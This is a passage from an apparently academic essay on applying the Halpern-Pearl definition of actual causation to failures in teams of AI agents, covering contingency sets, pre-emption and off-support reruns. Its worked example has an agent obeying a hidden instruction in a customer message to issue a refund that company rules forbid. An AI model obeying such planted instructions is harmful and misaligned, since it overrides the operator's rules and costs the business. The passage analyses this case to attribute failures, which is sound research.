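Sharma calls the result of the third method a "minimal sufficient set" and describes it as "in the spirit of" the Halpern-Pearl account. The set is sufficient to repair the failure, not to produce it. It is therefore a cause under the 2015 definition with an empty contingency set, so the method matches the Halpern-Pearl account more closely than he suggests. It can still miss causes that appear only when an analyst holds something else fixed.

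His agents were deterministic programs, so each rerun had only one possible outcome, and choosing a step again "changes nothing at all". He leaves open whether the results would apply to language models.

### Holding a later message fixed

Applying the full definition to a team of agents would mean holding some of their later actions at their actual values. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund that company rules forbid. Agent 1 obeys it. Agent 2, which handles any case that is still open, writes "already refunded, nothing to do". If agent 1 had refused, agent 2 would have obeyed the instruction itself. This is pre-emption, as in the example where team B withholds its update because team A has released one.

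To show that agent 1 caused the refund under the 2015 definition, an analyst has to change agent 1's action to a refusal and keep agent 2's action as it was. If the analyst keeps the text of agent 2's message, the run now contains a report of a refund that never happened. A third agent might email the customer to confirm the refund, or notice that it is missing and issue it. If the third agent issues it, the forbidden refund still occurs, and agent 1 appears not to have caused it.

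In an ordinary causal model, the equations specify what happens for every combination of values. Nobody has such equations for a language model, so the analyst has to run it on the contradictory record. Its response may then reflect how it handles contradictions rather than how the original failure came about. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar problem when an investigator removes an error from an agent's history but leaves the damage it did to the files or database. They call this combination "off-support", meaning that the system would not normally produce it.

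Holding a message fixed can also preserve the error under investigation. In the order with two errors, the calculation agent's message contains a total based on last year's prices. If an analyst corrects the price list but holds that message fixed, the total cannot change. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that a single false fact can spread through rounds of messages, so holding any later message that repeats it could have the same effect. The 2015 definition allows for this by letting the analyst try other contingency sets, including the empty one, before ruling out the first agent as a cause.

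Contingency sets for agents should therefore contain facts about what an agent did, such as "agent 2 issued no refund" or "the calculation left out the tax", rather than the exact words of its messages. The analyst can rerun agent 2 after agent 1's refusal and keep only the runs in which it issues no refund, so that its message fits the new history. If 5% of reruns qualify, 1,000 reruns give about 50 coherent runs to examine, though these may differ from the rest in other ways. If none qualify, the analyst can still block agent 2's refund, but the witness is then a situation that the agents would almost never produce on their own.
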